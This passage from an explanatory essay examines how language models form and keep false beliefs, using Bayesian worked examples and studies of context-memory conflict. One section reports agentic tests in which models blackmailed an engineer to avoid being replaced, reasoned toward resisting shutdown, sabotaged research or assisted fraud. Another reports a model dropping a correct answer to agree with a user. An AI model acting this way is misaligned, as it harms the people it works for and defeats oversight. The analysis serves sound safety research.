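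The belief also changed behaviour that the training did not cover. On factual questions that both versions of a model could answer, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" version. Without that option, the two versions scored about the same. So if the "incapable" version believed it was less able than the other, it was wrong, and the belief kept it from answering questions it could answer. The "incapable" version was also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop trying after being told an answer was wrong.

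None of this looks like emergent misalignment. The models gave malicious answers to at most 0.1 per cent of the questions that Betley and colleagues used, compared with 8.9 to 17.4 per cent for models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. So what a model learns beyond its examples depends on what the examples have in common.

Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses, and their evidence for beliefs in that sense is good, but role-playing would explain some of their results at least as well. The training instructions told each model that it was an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the researchers removed these instructions, or told the model to be a helpful assistant, 44 to 88 per cent of the effect remained, so it didn't depend entirely on the counselling scene. But training could still have given the model a new default character.

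The models' judgements about other people changed about as much as their judgements about themselves, even for a person who never appeared in the training, though someone who believes "I am incapable" has no reason to think that everyone else is incapable too. In one model, the researchers subtracted the probability score that each reply received after the neutral request "Say something." The effect then fell from more than 20 percentage points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the change in that model was therefore a greater tendency to produce certain sentences in any situation.

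A changed goal could also explain some of the behaviour. A model that says "I don't know" may have become less inclined to answer, without having any view of its own ability. Researchers might be able to distinguish these cases by asking the model, in a technical setting, how many of the next hundred questions it would get right if it had to answer them all. If it forecast 30 and then got 70 right, that would suggest a false belief. If it forecast 70 but still often declined questions it could answer, it would be imitating a diffident speaker or preferring to abstain. Researchers could also test how it responds to a record of its correct answers, but Wu and colleagues did not test responses to contrary evidence.

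The effect weakened but did not disappear when the reactions were no longer presented as the model's own. In Llama 3.1 8B, they shifted the test results by 22.0 points when the model gave them as its own replies, 16.5 points when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 points when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Labeling documents as false likewise offers only partial protection.

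### Stories about hostile machines

Anthropic has used a similar explanation for its own models. In tests it published in 2025, a model working as an agent in an invented company learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79 per cent.

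*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), a post on Anthropic's research blog, offers an explanation for this. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when a model was acting alone with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic situation, which "most likely" came from science fiction. Anthropic was firmer in a public statement quoted by The Next Web (2026), naming the source as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web calls this, on one reading, the simplest possible explanation.

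When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its later training on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct fell only slightly and soon levelled off. This suggests that the misconduct was present before the later training, but it doesn't show which texts produced it.

Changing the AI's name provides some further evidence that the model may be playing a role. In a test that gave it a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

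The researchers then tried to change what the model expected of an AI. They generated stories about AI characters who behave well, none specifically about blackmail, and trained a model on them before teaching it to hold conversations. This reduced misconduct. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

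Good stories might reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so the reduction doesn't show that bad stories caused it. The larger set also mixed fiction with plain statements of how Claude should behave, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to stories. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what makes the stories work, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

Their most efficient remedy was a small set of conversations, rather than stories, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests had cut the average rate of misconduct on three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Three million tokens of the advice conversations reduced misconduct about as much. This result makes more sense if the training changed the model's character or priorities than if the model had blackmailed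 people because it believed that AI systems do such things. Advice about human dilemmas would be an odd way to correct that belief.

The model's stated reasons suggest that it was pursuing a goal. In one published example, its reasoning was that its purpose was to serve American interests, that being shut down would end its ability to do so, and that blackmail was the most effective way to prevent the shutdown. The scenario had supplied the purpose, and the rest was reasoning about how to achieve it. A model can reach blackmail this way without stories about machines that fear death, although such stories may have made blackmail seem a natural next step.

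Anthropic found in 2025 that the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. A model that recognised the scenario as fiction and continued the plot should have misbehaved most when it thought the situation was invented. The finding counts against deliberate storytelling, but not against the model playing a role in general, because characters in stories also treat their situation as real.

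*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described other misconduct by leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Fiction is a less obvious explanation for assisting fraud, because stories about machines that refuse to be switched off aren't usually about helping someone commit fraud.

Researchers could test Anthropic's account more directly by training two models on the same texts, but leaving stories about hostile AI out of one set. If only the model trained on the stories resorted to blackmail, they could ask it to describe, as an outside observer would, how AI systems usually respond to being replaced. If it greatly overestimated how many resist, and behaved better after seeing accurate figures, a false belief would explain the blackmail well. If giving it a new name and character stopped the blackmail, it was probably playing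 a part. If it looked for other ways to avoid being replaced whatever its name, even after losing access to the engineer's emails, it had a goal of avoiding replacement.

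## Why can correct reasoning fail to remove a false belief?

Accurate figures correct a model's false belief only if the model gives them more weight than what it already believes. Careful reasoning doesn't guarantee this, because a learner can follow the laws of probability exactly, read the best available evidence against its belief, and still keep the belief and trust the evidence less.

### The robot's belief in numbers

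Bayes' rule is the formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence:

P(claim | evidence) = P(claim) × P(evidence | claim) ÷ P(evidence)

The bar means "given". The new probability of a claim is its prior probability multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, then divided by how likely the evidence was overall.

Suppose the robot stored the visitor's remark with a little doubt, giving "saints cannot die" a probability of 0.95. It also gives a probability of 0.7 that the chronicle is reliable, independent of whether saints can die. A reliable chronicle reports a death exactly when there was one, while an unreliable one, perhaps because the writer was careless or used "died" for entering a monastery, reports a death half the time, whether or not there was one. The events happened so long ago that if saints can die, this one did.

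Four combinations are possible before the robot starts reading:

| Combination | Prior | Chance of a reported death | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saints cannot die, chronicle trustworthy | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| Saints cannot die, chronicle untrustworthy | 0.285 | 0.5 | 0.1425 |
| Saints can die, chronicle trustworthy | 0.035 | 1 | 0.035 |
| Saints can die, chronicle untrustworthy | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.0075 |

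The products add up to 0.185, the probability the robot had assigned to reading of a death. After it reads of one, its belief that saints cannot die becomes 0.1425 ÷ 0.185, or 0.77, and its trust in the chronicle becomes 0.035 ÷ 0.185, or 0.19.

The robot considered it most likely that the saint was undying and the chronicle was trustworthy, but the report rules out that combination. Because the robot was surer about the saint, it keeps that false belief and loses most of its trust in the chronicle.

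More evidence helps, but how much depends on where it comes from:

| What the robot reads | Belief that saints cannot die | Trust in the first chronicle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| One report of the death | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| A second report in the same chronicle | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Instead, a report in an independent chronicle, equally trusted at the start | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The second row of reports from the same chronicle assumes that an untrustworthy chronicle makes a new error each time. Such a chronicle is less likely to report a death by chance twice than once, so the robot's trust in it recovers a little. If the chronicler always writes "died" when someone enters a monastery, his second report adds nothing and the belief stays at 0.77. A report from an independent chronicle raises the belief more, because that chronicle would have to make its own error. It also restores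 some of the robot's trust in the first chronicle.

Each independent report of a death divides the odds on the false belief that saints can't die by about 5.7, because such a report has a probability of 0.85 if saints can die and 0.15 if they can't. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.95 for the belief, the odds are 19 to 1, and two reports bring the probability below one half. If it starts at 0.999, the odds are 999 to 1. One report lowers the probability to 0.994, and it takes four to bring it below one half. If it starts at 0.999999, it takes eight.

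If the robot starts out certain (probability 1) that saints cannot die, no number of reports will change that belief. Both combinations in which saints can die have a prior of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. After one report, the robot is certain that the chronicle is untrustworthy. If it had also started out certain that the chronicle was trustworthy, the report would have had a probability of zero, and applying Bayes' rule would have meant dividing zero by zero. A system that stores probabilities to only a few decimal places can become certain by accident, by rounding 0.9999 up to 1.

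*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) uses the term "tenacious Bayesian" for a learner whose strong prior shifts only slowly in response to contrary evidence. In one example, the learner assigns a probability of 90 per cent to one of five possibilities and 2.5 per cent to each of the others. An onlooker could easily think such a learner is biased.

But the robot's calculation is correct. If it had believed that people cannot walk through walls, and the chronicle had described an abbot who did, we would want it to doubt the chronicle. Even Lord, Ross and Lepper, the psychologists whose 1979 experiment became the standard example of biased reasoning about evidence, considered it reasonable to be sceptical of reports of herbal cures for cancer. The same rule also protects a false belief from a good source. The robot's error is the 0.95 it got from a visitor before it opened the book.

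A correct learner also can't expect evidence to strengthen its belief on average. The robot estimated a 0.185 chance of reading about a death, which would lower its confidence to 0.77, and a 0.815 chance of not reading about one, which would raise its confidence to 0.99. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 0.95, the confidence it started with. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

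It holds only by the robot's own probabilities, which may be wrong about the source. Suppose the chronicle is trustworthy and the chance that saints can die is 5 per cent. The robot will then read of a death only 5 per cent of the time, and its average belief afterwards will be 0.98. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a general pattern of this sort for an agent who is unsure which of two processes produces her signals. If the process whose trustworthiness is in question is the more accurate one, a signal against her belief lowers her trust in that process, so she discounts the signal and her belief grows stronger on average. If the alternative process is more accurate, the effect reverses and extreme beliefs drift towards the middle.

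### How the same evidence can drive two learners apart

Two robots with different priors would both lower their belief after reading the chronicle, as long as neither was certain. In this example an untrustworthy chronicle is random, so at worst its report gives no information. Under other assumptions, the same report can raise one learner's belief and lower another's. Psychologists call this *belief polarisation* when each learner becomes surer of what it already thought.

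Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when two people can see the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions without either making an error. They considered people who agree about which facts influence which, and how strongly, but start with different probabilities for those facts. If other facts influence the evidence only through the disputed claim, both people must move in the same direction. If some other fact influences the evidence by another route, they may move in opposite directions.

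In one illustration, Smith and Jones leave an unfinished game of chess in a common room. Alice and Bob both correctly see from the board that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is better.

Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups reported holding their original view more strongly afterwards. Jern and colleagues show how someone reasoning correctly could do the same. In their example, Alice assigns a probability of 0.8 to the death penalty being a deterrent, and also 0.8 to most experts thinking it isn't. She assumes that studies usually get the right answer when the expert consensus is right, but that when the consensus is wrong, researchers'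 biases make each result equally likely to be right or wrong.

If the consensus is right, each study has a 0.9 chance of being correct, so the chance of one study in favour followed by one against is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the consensus is wrong, that chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts disagree with her, so her belief rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob, who has the opposite view of both the death penalty and the experts, goes from 0.20 to 0.12.

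A single report can have the same effect. In a 1975 study by Daniel Batson, people read a story about church leaders who hid evidence against the divinity of Jesus. Strong believers became more certain of their faith, and weaker believers became less certain. Jern and colleagues suggest that some readers may expect a true faith to face such attacks, while others would expect it to face hardly any. With their illustrative numbers, one report raises a believer's probability that the faith is true from 0.82 to 0.87 and lowers a sceptic's from 0.18 to 0.14.

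A single false belief is slow to correct, but a second one about where the contrary evidence comes from can turn that evidence into support for the first. Suppose the visitor had also said that saints have enemies who forge death notices for any saint who is still alive. If the robot thought these forgeries were common enough, it would consider a report of a saint's death slightly more likely if saints cannot die than if they can. The chronicle would then strengthen its false belief that saints cannot die. PARRY, the simulated paranoid patient, did something similar but cruder when it interpreted compliments as attempts to pacify it.

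To see how unusual such cases are, Jern and colleagues generated random probabilities for three simple arrangements of facts that allow polarisation. Two correct reasoners diverged in roughly 5 to 12 per cent of trials. They also tested 417 people on an invented medical problem. A patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes. Participants saw how common each disease was, then saw two test results that pointed to different classes, so at least one result was wrong.

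For some participants, one test result named the most common disease in the more likely class and the other named a very rare disease. A correct reasoner should dismiss the rare-disease result as false and become surer of the more likely class. When the researchers first asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent of these participants became surer, compared with 22 per cent of a control group whose results named only the classes. Without that question, the most common response was to become less sure, though more people still became surer than in the control group. People's reasoning therefore moved in the correct direction on average, despite many individual exceptions.

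Jern and colleagues' analysis shows that polarisation alone isn't proof of an error, for people or for machines. To find an error, we have to know what each learner assumed about the source. Nobody recorded what the participants in the earlier studies assumed about experts or about attacks on religion, and Jern and colleagues don't claim to have explained what those people were thinking.

Learners who agree completely about what the evidence means can still diverge by some measures. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* treats each learner's set of probabilities as a direction in space and measures the angle between two of them. According to the paper, when two learners each give 96 per cent to a different possibility, the angle tends to grow as evidence comes in. Evidence against the possibilities that neither learner favours can widen the angle by shrinking the small probabilities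 they had in common. Both learners may simply be ruling out the same errors while still disagreeing about the main question, so a wider angle doesn't mean that either is moving away from the truth.

### When contrary evidence looks like support

A learner that misreads evidence can do much worse than the robot. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models an agent that makes one kind of mistake but otherwise applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

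The agent starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of signals. Each signal points to the true hypothesis with probability θ, which is more than one half. Once the agent leans towards a hypothesis, it always reads supporting signals correctly, but it unknowingly misreads each contrary signal as support with probability q.

Suppose it leans towards the false hypothesis. It will see apparent support whenever a signal is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − θ, and whenever it misreads a correct one, which has a probability of q × θ. It therefore sees more support than opposition when

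(1 − θ) + qθ > ½

qθ > θ − ½

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

If signals are right 60 per cent of the time, the threshold is a misreading rate of about 0.17. An agent that misreads one in five of the signals against its false belief will see 52 per cent of all signals as supporting it. On average, each new signal then makes the agent more confident, and it may never correct the belief.

Rabin and Schrag calculated how often an agent that misreads some of the signals contradicting its current belief becomes practically certain of a false hypothesis, given an unlimited number of signals. If signals are 60 per cent accurate and the agent starts with no opinion, this happens 18 per cent of the time when it misreads a quarter of contrary signals, and 34 per cent of the time when it misreads half. If it misread them all, its first signal would settle its belief, and the figure would be 40 per cent. An agent that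 starts out giving the false hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and misreads half of contrary signals becomes practically certain of that hypothesis 72 per cent of the time.

Weak evidence makes the problem worse. As θ approaches one half, the threshold approaches zero, so even a slight tendency to misread evidence is enough to sustain a false belief. An agent that starts with a false opinion and receives only very weak signals will almost certainly keep that opinion permanently. More of the same evidence can't help, because the agent reads most of it as support.

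The model also implies that an observer who knows an agent misreads evidence may think the agent's belief is probably false, even when the agent has counted more signals for it than against it. Suppose signals are 75 per cent accurate and the agent misreads 95 per cent of those that contradict its belief. If it has counted four signals for the belief and three against, it will put the odds in favour at 3 to 1, while the observer will put them at only 0.63 to 1. Rabin and Schrag explain that some of the apparent support was really opposition, so most of the signals the agent received probably went against its belief. If the count were five to two, the agent's odds would rise to 27 to 1, but the observer's would fall slightly, to 0.62 to 1. Such mixed counts are rare for an agent this biased, and in general its favoured hypothesis is still more likely to be true than false.

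It can be reasonable to interpret an unclear signal using what one already knows. A teacher who thinks a pupil is good may reasonably assume that the pupil understood, despite giving a vague answer. According to Rabin and Schrag, the mistake comes next, when the teacher treats the resulting good mark as new evidence that the pupil is good. The teacher's earlier opinion produced the mark, so using the mark to support that opinion counts the same information twice.

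People seem to make such errors. Rabin and Schrag cite a 1983 experiment in which Darley and Gross showed students a video of a girl in either a prosperous or a poor neighbourhood. Some students from each group then watched the same second video, in which she answered questions with mixed success. Students who thought she was well off rated her reading at grade 4.67 on average if they had seen the second video, and 4.29 if they hadn't. Among students who thought she was poor, the averages were 3.71 and 3.90. By the analysis of Jern and colleagues, the students might still have reasoned correctly if they made suitable assumptions about her answers, but double counting is at least as plausible.

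### Trapped priors

Some writers on human bias use the term *trapped prior* for a false belief that no experience can shift. Their usual example is a phobia. A person terrified of dogs spends an hour in a room with a calm, tail-wagging Rottweiler. The person perceives a mixture of the dog's behaviour and the expectation that dogs are dangerous, and the expectation is so strong that the hour is terrifying. The person leaves with one more memory of a terrifying dog and is more afraid than before.

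In a correct calculation, a strong prior can't by itself reverse the direction in which evidence moves a belief. It only affects how far the belief moves. If a wagging tail is more common among safe dogs than dangerous ones, seeing one should reduce the fear a little, however great it was. Jern and colleagues give an example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether it stops on red, black or green. No correct reasoner could do that, because the average of its possible future beliefs must equal its present one, so if some results would strengthen the belief, others must weaken it.

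A prior can stay trapped only if its probability is exactly 1 or the learner updates incorrectly. One proposed error is that the learner records its conclusion but not the probability. Suppose that 99 of the last 100 dogs seemed dangerous, and that safe dogs wag their tails five times as often as dangerous ones. On seeing a wagging tail, the learner should lower its estimate that this dog is dangerous from 0.99 to about 0.95, which is still high enough to justify leaving the room. But if it then records the dog simply as dangerous, it has counted 100 dangerous dogs out of 101, and its estimate that the next dog will be dangerous rises from 0.9900 to 0.9901. If it had counted the dog as 0.95 of a dangerous one, that estimate would have fallen to 0.9896.

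The two results differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but they move in opposite directions. After a thousand friendly dogs, the learner that keeps only verdicts will be more certain than ever that dogs are dangerous. An encounter can reduce the fear only if the learner's verdict is "safe", which is more likely when the learner expects little danger from the start. This would also explain why therapists usually begin with pictures of dogs or a puppy in a cage.

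The same error would make the robot's belief permanent. A correct learner that began at 0.95 would fall to 0.09 after three independent chronicles reported the death. But suppose the robot decides after each report that the chronicle is probably wrong, discards it, and returns to 0.95. Each decision is sensible on its own, since a single chronicle only lowers the belief to 0.77, which is still above one half. But the robot will have the same belief after a thousand chronicles, because it never combines their evidence. Diller's rule of rejecting any assertion that contradicts existing knowledge has the same weakness.

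*Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes a feedback loop that strengthens a belief in a similar way. Its learner has two rival ways of evaluating a growing body of text, and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its opinion of the text depends on which way it prefers, and the text in turn affects that preference. After one new stage of the text, the probability of the favoured way rises to about 0.86, and after two more it reaches 0.99. By then the learner will evaluate almost anything it reads in that way.

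One reply to the idea of trapped priors suggests that a learner could break such loops by not using its verdicts on individual cases as evidence for its general belief. The learner would store what it observed, such as a wagging tail, and redo its verdicts whenever its general belief changed. A person who had since met many gentle dogs could then decide that the Rottweiler they had judged unfriendly had probably been friendly too. This requires a memory of the original observations, which people and language models often lack.

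Correct reasoning can also fail to remove a false belief because the learner has never considered the truth. Someone may take every report of a polar bear in California as a joke or a mistake, and this explains the reports well enough that they never consider that the bear might be real. Further reports then don't make a real bear seem more likely, because a learner can only raise the probability of a hypothesis it has.

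### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses a *misspecified model* if it leaves out the truth or gives it a probability of zero. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a correct user of Bayes' rule who has such a model and keeps receiving evidence. Under fairly general conditions, the learner's probability gathers on whichever of its hypotheses come closest to the truth. "Closest" has an exact meaning here. If the true probability of each possible observation is p and a hypothesis gives it q, the distance between them is

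sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over all possible observations

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, and it measures how much worse the hypothesis predicts the evidence, on average, than the truth would.

Suppose the robot is certain that saints cannot die but has no fixed opinion on how often chronicles wrongly report their deaths. It reads many independent chronicles, 90 per cent of which report that a saint died. The best explanation it can accept is that chronicles wrongly report saints' deaths 90 per cent of the time, and it becomes practically certain of that. Its false belief about saints has produced a false belief about chronicles. Because it predicts the next chronicle as well as anyone could, testing those predictions could not reveal either false belief.

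Now suppose the robot considers only two error rates, 30 and 50 per cent. After ten chronicles, nine of which report a death, the odds of 50 per cent over 30 have grown by a factor of 71. The robot will soon be almost certain that the rate is 50 per cent, yet it will keep expecting deaths in half of all chronicles and finding them in nine tenths. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the robot would have to check separately whether even the better one fits the evidence.

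A learner with a wrong model may never settle on a belief. Berk gave an example in which the probabilities never converge, and the same can happen with a fair coin. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time and that it does so three quarters of the time. Both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on the second hypothesis by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 100 tosses a difference of ten is ordinary, and it gives odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. The learner is therefore usually very sure of one of two false hypotheses, and with further tosses, whichever of heads or tails is behind will move ahead and the learner will become just as sure of the other.

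Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, identified conditions under which the learner settles on a single hypothesis even though its model may be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the main result to much richer sets of hypotheses and found conditions that determine how fast the learner approaches the closest ones. A richer set usually contains a hypothesis nearer the truth, but the learner still can't reject a false claim that is part of every hypothesis in the set.

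Evidence does correct a false belief when the learner gives the truth a probability above zero, correctly judges how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and keeps receiving evidence that the truth and the false belief predict differently. Berk contrasts his result with this case, in which the learner settles on the true value. For the robot, the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a rough estimate of how many chronicles this would take. If saints can die, 85 per cent of independent chronicles will report this death, and each chronicle will on average divide the odds on the false belief by about 3.4. About six chronicles would lower the robot's confidence in the false belief from 0.999 to even odds.

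In Rabin and Schrag's model, a learner can misread some of the signals that contradict its current belief and still reach the truth, as long as the share it misreads is below a threshold. The threshold is one third when signals are 75 per cent accurate. More accurate signals raise it, but never above one half, so a learner that holds a false belief and misreads most of what contradicts it tends to grow more confident even if every signal is correct.

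Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. If a hundred chronicles all copied the death from one monastery's records, the robot should treat them as a single report, and its belief would stay at 0.77. If it treated them as independent, it would reach the truth, but the same method would have led it to a falsehood just as quickly if the monastery had been wrong.

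## Do language models misread texts that conflict with what they have learned?

When the robot read the chronicle, it had to weigh a belief against a text. A language model is in a similar position whenever someone gives it a document and asks a question about it. It can draw on what it learned in training, which researchers call its *parametric knowledge* because it is stored in the model's parameters, and on its *context*, which is all the text it has been given when it answers. The two usually agree, and when they do, nobody can tell which one produced the answer.

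Researchers study *context-memory conflicts*, in which a text in the model's context disagrees with what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge). *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes these from conflicts between two documents in the context, and from conflicts within the parametric knowledge, where the model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question.

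### Changing a fact in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set the pattern for these experiments. They took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, each with a passage that contained the answer, and replaced that answer with a different one throughout the passage. For example, the altered passage might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. When asked where the tower is, a model that relies on the passage will answer Rome, and one that relies on its training will answer Paris.

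Early studies seemed to disagree about how often models follow a text that conflicts with what they have learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that the models in the 2021 study kept to the remembered answer 47 per cent of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models followed the text 96 per cent of the time when it was a fluent passage supporting the false answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A passage about Paris with only the city's name swapped may still mention the Seine and the French government, so a model that answers Paris may have taken the whole passage into account.

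When Xie and colleagues gave models mixed evidence, the models became more resistant to text that conflicted with what they had learned, particularly on well-known facts. The amount of text also matters. In a 2022 study, models given 50 to 100 passages at once relied on memory less than 3.6 per cent of the time.

Developers have long since replaced those models, and newer ones seldom just repeat what they learned in training. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping totals and the order of events consistent. They asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions about the real and invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine did worse with the invented versions, by up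 to 15.7 percentage points on one type of question. But their wrong answers rarely matched the correct answers for the real subject. Familiar material apparently helps models reason in some way other than supplying the answer. The study tests conflict only mildly, though, because an article about an invented space programme contradicts nothing the model has learned.

Instructions also make a large difference. In Jeripity Venkata's *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models answered 200 factual questions, each with a document that gave a wrong answer. When told to use only the document, they gave its answer 97.8 per cent of the time on average, and never the correct one. So these models can report what a document claims even when it conflicts with what they have learned, but they have difficulty when they also have to judge whether the claim is true.

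### Four responses to a contradiction

One of those questions asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965. The document called him a politician. A model could respond in four ways:

| What the model does | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Follows the document | Seki is a politician. |
| Ignores it | Seki is an astronomer. |
| Blends the two | Seki is an astronomer who went into politics. |
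| Reinterprets it | Seki is an astronomer, and the document is about a politician with the same name. |

Only the last response repeats the robot's error. The model keeps its belief and also accepts the document, by misreading it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to this response. It listed what it had learned about the astronomer and added that there might be "another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician". The study counted this as following the document because the final answer agreed with it. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick went further and replied that there is indeed a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, though no such village exists. The study also counted this reply as following the document.

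Scoring by the final answer can therefore hide a reinterpretation. The study put answers that matched neither side, such as hedges and inventions, in a third category, which probably included some blends. This category made up 22 to 51 per cent of answers about obscure subjects, depending on the model, and the main analysis left it out.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer doesn't make the classification much easier. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two different instructions. The reasoning in these pairs scored 0.78 for similarity, compared with 0.82 when the answers agreed and 0.14 for unrelated questions. Most of the reasoning listed facts about the subject, and the decision often depended on a sentence at the end.

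Few studies test whether models reinterpret texts that conflict with what they have learned. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) notes that most research on conflicting information tests whether models detect a conflict and which side they choose, whereas people often look for an explanation under which both statements could be true.

Such explanations are sometimes right. *Who's Who* (2024) built a set of questions from Wikipedia articles about different people or things with the same name. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), people labelled disagreements among search results, and one label was for sources that merely complement each other. So guessing that there are two men called Tsutomu Seki is not clearly a mistake. To test for the robot's error, researchers need a text that leaves no reasonable doubt about its meaning.

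### Rabbits that cannot breed

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a test by altering well-known problems. In a classic puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual sequence. In another case, the text said that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs, and a model treated this statement as a typing error.

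The models' false belief here was about the question itself. They took it for the familiar one, and then interpreted the words to fit.

The researchers wrote 164 altered problems, 84 in mathematics and 80 puzzles, and compared models with and without long reasoning. They scored only the attempts whose opening showed that the model had understood the new condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B got 74 per cent of these attempts right without long reasoning and 38 per cent with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80 to 66 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 70.

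Qwen3-32B understood the condition in 96 per cent of attempts when it reasoned at length, compared with 84 per cent when it didn't. The extra reasoning helped it notice the unusual condition, but then gave it more opportunity to find reasons to disregard it.

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns: finding other meanings for the question, suspecting an error in it, and attending to only part of it. Only the first is the robot's error, while the second is closer to losing trust in the chronicle. These scores combine all three with ordinary calculation mistakes, so they don't measure how often models reinterpreted a text. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers warn that mathematics and puzzles may not represent other subjects.

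### "I believe that..."

What a model has learned can also lead it to misread a person's statement of belief. James Zou, a data scientist, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what percentage they believe humans use. The correct answer is 10 per cent, because the question is about the user's belief. According to Zou, the model won't acknowledge that belief and instead explains that the idea is a myth.

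*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. GPT-4o was 98.2 per cent accurate at acknowledging a speaker's stated belief when the belief was true, but 64.4 per cent accurate when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the speaker said "I believe", and older models were 38.6 per cent less likely.

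This is a misreading because the question is about what the speaker believes. The model's answer should not depend on whether that belief agrees with what the model has learned about brains, but it does. If a pilgrim told the robot "I believe this saint died in 1170" and asked what he, the pilgrim, believed, the robot would make the same mistake by telling him what it had learned about monasteries instead of repeating his belief.

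The models may have understood the "I believe" sentences and corrected the speaker anyway. When the belief was a third person's, as in "Mary believes that...", the newer models were only 1.6 per cent less accurate if it was false. They can evidently report someone else's false belief, so most of their trouble with "I believe" probably comes from a tendency to correct users. The older models were 15.5 per cent less accurate on third-person beliefs that were false, which looks more like real confusion between what someone believes and what is true.

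The exact figures are now mainly of historical interest because all 24 models were released before the study appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI has since gone from GPT-4o to GPT-6. But the results on DeepSeek R1 show that training a model to reason at length did not by itself solve the problem.

### Giving way to a false claim

Other models have the opposite fault and abandon a true belief because someone contradicts it. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) includes a conversation in which Grok 4.1 correctly answered that the skin is the largest organ in the human body. When the user said they thought it was the liver, Grok changed its answer to the liver, explaining that this would be right if the question were about internal organs. Grok reinterpreted the question so that the user's false claim would be true, much as the robot changed the meaning of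 a word to protect its own belief.

Documents can have a similar effect. *Task Matters* (2025) used generated passages that contradicted what a model believed, some plausible and some not. If a model believed that debris from an asteroid impact had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a finding from this research that GPT-5.2 answered 89.2 per cent of questions correctly when it had to rely on its own knowledge, but only 33.7 per cent when it also saw a plausible contradicting passage.

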